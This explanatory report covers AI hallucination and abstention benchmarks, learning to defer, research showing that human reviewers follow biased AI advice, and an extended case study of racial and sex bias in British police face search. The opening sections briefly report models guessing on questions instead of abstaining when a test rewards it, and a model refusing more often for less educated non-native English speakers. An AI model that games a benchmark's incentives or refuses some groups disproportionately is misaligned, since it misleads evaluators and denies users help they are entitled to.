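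A rate of 59% is a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, which answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions, or more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

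A low rate can also come at the price of fewer correct answers. On the test's older and larger set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported both accuracy and hallucination rate for two models, which is enough to work out how often each was wrong:

| Share of all questions | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
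| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Argon and GPT-6 Astra are about equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, as it might in a pharmacy, Argon scores 27.5 and GPT-6 Astra scores 6.4. Someone who checks every answer anyway would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

Argon's rate was 15% on those older questions and 4% on the new ones, so the figure depends heavily on the questions asked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own post about GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured about 50%. Figures that far apart can't be measures of the same thing, so a buyer needs to know what each is a percentage of.

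When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the companies training them, for attempting every question. An abstention on such a test scores the same as an error, so *c* in Chow's terms is 1 and guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. If the test subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

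Models guess less than they did a year ago. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found guessing rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, on different questions. But training for other skills can make models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) reported in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining questions that have no answer or leave out something essential.

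AA-Omniscience gives no results by group of users, although abstention rates can differ between groups too. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave Claude 3 Opus the same questions with different descriptions of the person asking. It refused about 11% of the time when the person was described as a less educated non-native speaker of English, and 3.6% when there was no description. A developer that trains a chatbot to abstain more should therefore count both refusals and errors for each group.

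### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention, as if the person who takes over were equally good at everything. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption. Developers collect cases for which they have both the true answer and a person's answer, and train the system to decide who should handle each case. It minimises the errors of the pair:

(the model's errors on the cases it keeps) + (the person's errors on the cases it hands over)

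The two approaches can make opposite choices. Here a hospital has 100 blurred X-rays and 100 sharp X-rays of patients without a chest tube:

| | Model is right | Radiologist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 70% | 60% |
| Sharp, no tube | 85% | 97% |

With *c* at 0.2, Chow's rule sends the blurred images, where the model is below 80%, to the radiologist and leaves the sharp ones to the model. The radiologist makes 40 errors and the model makes 15, for a total of 55. A system that has learned to defer sends the sharp images to the radiologist and leaves the blurred ones to the model, which reduces the total to 33.

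In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system that leaves the original model unchanged and uses its scores to learn when a clinician is more likely to be right. Compared with the usual reading by two specialists, it would have cut false positives on past British breast scans by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the specialists' workload by 66%. These are overall figures from old records, so they don't show how each group of patients would fare in a working clinic.

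The method requires correct answers from a source other than the person reviewing the cases. If the training labels are the radiologist's own diagnoses, the radiologist appears never to be wrong and the system learns to defer too often. The reviewer may also be prejudiced. A model that is less accurate on one group's job applications will send more of them to a recruiter, and if the recruiter undervalues that group, its members are no better off. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel showed in 2018 that a system can learn to allow for a reviewer's bias, but only if it has data that reveal the bias.

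### Does a human reviewer correct the bias?

Many organisations have a person approve every decision instead of choosing which cases to hand over. Laws often call for human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The assumption is that a reviewer will notice when the model is unfair.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in hiring. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, whose names and group memberships indicated their race. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had set to favour a particular race or none.

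People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The advice sometimes influenced even people who had a low opinion of it. Wilson told HR Dive, a trade news site, that people accepted the system's bias unless it was obvious.

The participants were not choosing colleagues they would have to work with, and real recruiters might take more care. But professionals are also susceptible. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time on their own. A standard model's advice raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model, which might for example diagnose pneumonia in anyone over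 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. Accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level when the clinicians also saw which part of the X-ray the biased model had relied on, which should have revealed the bias. The improvement over the biased advice alone was small enough to be due to chance.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it lets an agency justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work, and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight has worked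 in tests. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead.

The strongest evidence against a blanket version of this critique comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each family reported to them. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores, and that staff were more likely to overrule a score when it was wrong. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated in 2022 that following the scores alone would have left a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

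Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, the hotline's staff had information of their own, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A recruiter reading the same CV as the model has no other information to check its recommendation against. Police officers checking a suggested face match are in much the same position if they have only the two photographs.

### Making review more effective

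The most direct way to keep reviewers from following wrong advice is to withhold the model's answer until they have formed a view. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs in 2021, including one that required people to decide before they saw the advice and one that made them wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when they got the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a manager who goes by staff preference may well choose the least effective design.

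When a model abstains, hiding its guess from the human reviewer can help. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with people identifying animals in wildlife photographs. Telling people that the model had abstained made them more accurate, as long as they did not see its guess. Britain's benefits department goes further and hides from its staff that a model referred the case.

Making reviewers aware of prejudice helps only a little. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, first taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made people up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. That effect is small compared with the influence of the AI system, which could sway nine choices in ten.

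An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their work. Airports do this when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If a manager mixes 50 decisions known to be wrong into a month's work and reviewers overturn 10, they catch 20% of errors. If a model gets 4% of group A's cases and 20% of group B's wrong, reviewers with that catch rate would reduce group B's error rate only to 16%. They would have to catch 80% of group B's errors to bring its rate down to 4%. Ugale (2026) makes a similar case for fraud detection in *Bias in the Loop*, arguing that agencies should audit how examiners use a risk score as well as whether the score is accurate.

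Effective human review is expensive because the organisation has to pay for reviewers' time. It also delays decisions for the people whose cases are reviewed. If the model abstains more often for one group, people in that group wait longer on average.

### Restricting, warning and withdrawing

When neither abstention nor review is good enough, the organisation can restrict the model to uses where tests show that it performs well. A hospital might use a skin-cancer model only on the skin types for which it has enough test results. This prevents errors on the excluded patients but also denies them the model's benefits, and they are often the patients whom medicine already served worst. They lose little if they promptly see a dermatologist instead, but if the clinic has no dermatologist, they are left with no service rather than a less accurate one.

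A vendor can also restrict what a model is used for. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering customers software that guessed people's sex, age and emotions from their faces, the kind of product tested in *Gender Shades*. It kept the software for limited uses, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, who would have been worse off if Microsoft had withdrawn it entirely.

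Warnings are the easiest measure for an organisation, but they move the work to the user. A nurse can't act on "This system can make mistakes". The US Food and Drug Administration gave a more useful warning about pulse oximeters in February 2021, when it told doctors that the devices could be less accurate on dark skin and advised them to go by changes in a patient's readings over time instead of a fixed cut-off. The patient still bears the risk if a busy doctor forgets this advice.

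Withdrawing a model replaces its errors with those of whatever is used instead. OpenAI had a tested earlier version of GPT-4o to restore. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had no such fallback in August 2020. A-level exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to each school's past results. The algorithm lowered about 39% of teachers' grades. Small classes mostly kept the grades their teachers gave, which favoured private schools.

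The government abandoned the adjustment four days after results day and let students have the grades their teachers had given them. The share of A and A* grades then reached 38%, compared with about 25% the year before. Students whom the algorithm had marked down gained, but universities had to find room for more of them than planned, and applicants' grades from earlier years counted for less.

### Comparing the model with the people it replaced

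A known bias isn't by itself a reason to withdraw a model, because the people who did the job before were probably biased too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs that were identical apart from the name. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Laboratory comparisons may miss this kind of human bias, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' study showed no such preference when they chose without AI.

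The fair comparison gives the same cases to each process. Say that an employer does this with 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups:

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 200 | 300 |
| Model alone | 100 | 200 |
| Recruiters who see the model's advice | 120 | 240 |

The model looks more biased than the recruiters by one measure, since it is twice as likely to reject a qualified person from group B as one from group A, while they are one and a half times as likely. But if the employer withdrew it, the recruiters would wrongly reject another 100 people in each group. If the model had wrongly rejected 350 people from group B, it would still make fewer errors in total than the recruiters (450 against 500), but only group A would benefit, and group B would be worse off than under the recruiters. In that case, the employer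 should stop using the model for that decision until it is repaired. The third row matters most if staff will keep making the final choice, because it describes the process applicants will go through.

Using past performance ratings to decide who counts as qualified can hide recruiters' bias. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes research in which managers with stronger implicit bias spent less time with minority workers, who then put in less effort and seemed to confirm the managers' low opinion. An employer that used those workers' results to judge who was qualified would conclude that its prejudiced recruiters had been right. Work samples marked by people who don't know the applicant's group are a better standard.

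A comparison within one organisation also doesn't show what happens when many organisations buy the same model. If three employers' recruiters each wrongly reject 30% of qualified people from a group, and their mistakes are independent, 2.7% of those people are rejected by all three. If the employers instead share a model that wrongly rejects 20% and gives the same answer each time, all three reject the same 20%. Each employer makes fewer mistakes than its recruiters did, but a qualified person from the group is about seven times as likely to be rejected by all three.

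## A known bias in service: British police face search

Every police force in England and Wales searches the same national database of faces with the same software, so a fault in it can bring an innocent person under suspicion anywhere in the country. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, has known since 2024 that the software returns more false matches for women and for Black and Asian people. Police raised the software's match threshold to reduce the problem, lowered it again a month later, and were still waiting for replacement software in November 2026.

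### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs of people police have arrested. Suppose a shop's camera records a thief whom nobody recognises. The investigating officer sends a still, called the *probe image*, to a trained operator, who runs it through the software. The software scores how closely the face resembles each custody photograph and returns a ranked list of candidates who score above a set threshold. The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

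If police have never arrested the thief, every candidate the search returns is the wrong person. The people at risk from a false match are therefore those whose photographs are in the database, including some whom police released without charge. In 2012, a judge ruled that police were keeping such people's photographs unlawfully (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). Nine years later, the government's biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody photographs indefinitely.

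The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021, and according to Wilding, searches rose from nearly 20,000 that year to 85,000 the next. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that Home Office tests in 2022 found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

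### The laboratory's test

The Home Office then commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results for the version in police use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The laboratory did not compare that version with newer releases, so the results don't show whether a routine update from Cognitec would have helped.

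The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Each posed for custody-style photographs and for others, including selfies, taken with phones and cameras indoors and outdoors. The researchers added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches using other photographs of the volunteers. For another 3,914 searches, they removed the volunteer's photograph from the gallery, so that any candidate returned would be wrong.

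With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two, and it could not process the photograph in the remaining one. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the right person is not in the database. The threshold is meant to prevent this. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate scoring above the threshold.

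| Threshold | Found, Asian | Found, white | Found, Black | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
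| 0.70 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

News reports said the software was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match for a Black woman as for a white woman. That ratio comes from the same threshold, where the rate for white women was 0.1%. It is very imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15% for their rate, and because there were so few false matches for white volunteers. The 0.04% rate for white volunteers of both sexes represents roughly one false match in about 1,600 searches. The gap between white volunteers and the others is still far too large to be due to chance.

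### One threshold, two gaps

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then found Asian volunteers 98% of the time, white volunteers 91% and Black volunteers 87%. It found Black men least often, at 83%. The software tends to give high scores to false matches between Black women and relatively low scores to true matches of Black men, so a threshold high enough to exclude the false matches also excludes some of the true ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require an operator to judge a suspect's race from the probe image, which may be blurred.

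The two gaps harm different people. A false match can lead police to an innocent person, while a missed match leaves a crime unsolved and mostly harms its victim. Anyone who thinks a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed lead should prefer the gap at 0.9 to the gap at 0.8.

The best compromise in the table is 0.85. At that setting, the software found Black and white volunteers at rates within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, and the differences in false positives were too small for the laboratory to call statistically significant. Police could not simply adopt the setting, because the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, while even the right person may score low in a search using a blurred security camera still.

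The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so each search has many more chances to match a lookalike. If each set of 180,000 photographs carried the same independent risk, the overall false positive rate of 0.2% at 0.85 would rise to about 19%. This is a rough estimate, because the laboratory did not test a gallery of that size.

Who appears in the wrong results also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the searches had matched arrest figures for the six groups:

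| | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the laboratory assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates. It concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than the software's bias. The shares in police use will differ again, because the real database holds unequal numbers of people from each group.

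### The threshold goes up and comes down

In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister Sarah Jones set out when the Home Office and its ministers learned of the bias. Together with Wilding and Boffey's reporting, her answer gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares its first findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their national council orders a higher threshold |
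| October 2024 | The council reverses the order, and Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

Internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, explain the reversal. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but forces complained that a once-effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

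Whether the forces were right depends on how many of those 420 searches had included the right person. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches. If the results were similar for police images, most of the lost leads were false and investigators were better off without them. If poor image quality also pushed true matches below the threshold, police lost real suspects. A force could have found out by following up a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold excluded. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of those candidates were correct, and the 56% and 14% figures alone can't show this because they include both correct and incorrect candidates.

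The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the search found "over 99%" of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the overall share found was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher only at lower thresholds. Police were therefore probably using 0.8 or less, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The summary omits this rate and describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

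### The argument over the lower threshold

The Home Office argues that face search helps police catch violent offenders and identify missing or dead people, and that a match is only a lead. On this view, a low threshold is like a sensitive medical screening test, which is acceptable if someone competent checks every positive result before it causes harm. People who are wrongly matched never find out if an operator rejects the match. The police council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025.

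Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the London force's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes the association of elected commissioners who oversee local forces as saying that the absence of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". The campaign group Liberty (2026) argued that the police "cannot be left to mark their own homework".

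Outside scrutiny was weak while police made these decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The biometrics commissioner's post had also been vacant for almost a year until that November, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

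### Whether officers catch the false matches

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian descent, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had been working when the burglary happened and had never visited the town. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers interviewed him, and he told Wilding that they laughed at how little he resembled the man in the picture. His photograph was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021 after someone attacked him.

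Thames Valley Police acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, however, and in its defence cited the officers' own comparison of the images before they arrested him, a check meant to catch the software's mistakes.

Wilding also describes a Black man whom South Wales Police wrongly arrested over stalking offences after he appeared 32nd on a list of suggested matches. The force paid him damages in November 2025. Wilding does not say whether the search used the national database. The right person was always first or second on the list when the laboratory used clear photographs, apart from the one photograph the software couldn't process, so candidates far down a list deserve much more suspicion. Shorter lists would be an easy additional safeguard, although they would probably lose some true matches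 when images are blurred.

Even good checking would not remove the gap between groups. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom are in the gallery. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.8, 99 of the searches for Black women and one of those for white women would return a false match. Officers who reject 90% of false matches in both groups would still let through about ten for Black women and, on average, 0.1 for white women, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

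The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, describes findings that undercut the Home Office's case:

- Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting.
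- Some made too few enquiries to corroborate a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on it so heavily that they took inappropriate action.
- Some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.
- Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

These are failures of the safeguard police relied on when they lowered the threshold. The Home Office had said in December 2025 that police had reissued their training and guidance, but the inspectors evidently still found investigators who had missed their main point. Bot Mutiny's account gives no number for these investigators.

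Forces also don't always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Without a record of why someone became a suspect, nobody can count how many innocent people the software has brought to police attention, and those people may never find out. The absence of reported wrongful arrests in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that there had been none.

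According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Under the stricter threshold, only 14% of searches did. If the 74% figure is comparable with the police council's earlier ones, police have not gone back to that threshold.

### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and an almost identical gallery in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Its scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's. Every true match scored 3,981 or more, and the highest-scoring false match reached 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and returned no one in the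 3,914 searches for people who were not in it, so there was no gap between groups.

Gaps do appear when the threshold is outside that range. The fairest comparison with Cognitec uses settings at which the two products have similar overall false positive rates:

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches found | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positives, all | 2.7% | 2.0% |
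| False positives, white | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| False positives, Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| False positives, Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| False positives, Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia's false positives are spread much more evenly across groups, and the differences at this setting were not statistically significant. But when its threshold is set too high, it finds people in some groups less often than others. At a threshold of 7,727, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women, the reverse of Cognitec's pattern at 0.9.

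The test is good evidence that Idemia's software is better, but weaker evidence that it will be free of bias in police use. There were no false positives in about 590 searches for Black women, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The upper limit is higher than that, because all of those searches came from the same 60 women.

The margin between 3,051 and 3,981 could also shrink in practice. The closest lookalike among 19 million photographs will probably score higher than the closest among 180,000, and a blurred probe image will lower the right person's score. Poor custody photographs also make matching harder, a problem that a Scottish watchdog raised in Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*. If the scores of true and false matches overlap, police will again have to choose between missing suspects and accusing lookalikes,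 though the gaps between groups will probably be smaller. The Home Office can check whether they overlap by testing the software on real probe images whose subjects police have since identified by other means.

The new algorithm is not yet in general use. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026, and it told Wilding and Boffey that it expected the software to become operational that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) says that forces will be able to roll out the algorithm "from next year". By then police chiefs will have known about the bias for more than two years. The only change known to have reduced it in service lasted about a month.

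### A pause in Essex and a proposed law

Live face recognition scans passers-by and compares them with a list of wanted people. Essex Police, by contrast, stopped using it after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing protects people while the force investigates, but it gives up any arrests the cameras would have led to. Pausing the national search would give up more, because every force relies on it. Raising the search's threshold was a milder precaution, since police could still follow up the strongest matches.

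According to POST, Parliament's science research service, no Act of Parliament specifically governs police face recognition. Forces rely on common law, general legislation and codes of practice. The government now proposes a dedicated law under which forces could use only technology that has been independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The details are due in a Police Reform Bill.

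A duty to test would not have changed what happened with the national database, because an independent laboratory had already tested the software and found the bias. Police chiefs correctly chose a higher threshold, then reversed the decision. Nobody outside the Home Office and the police had both the test results and the power to insist on the higher threshold. The proposed watchdog could fill that gap if it sees test results as soon as the police do. The November announcement neither mentions a duty to publish those results nor sets a limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.
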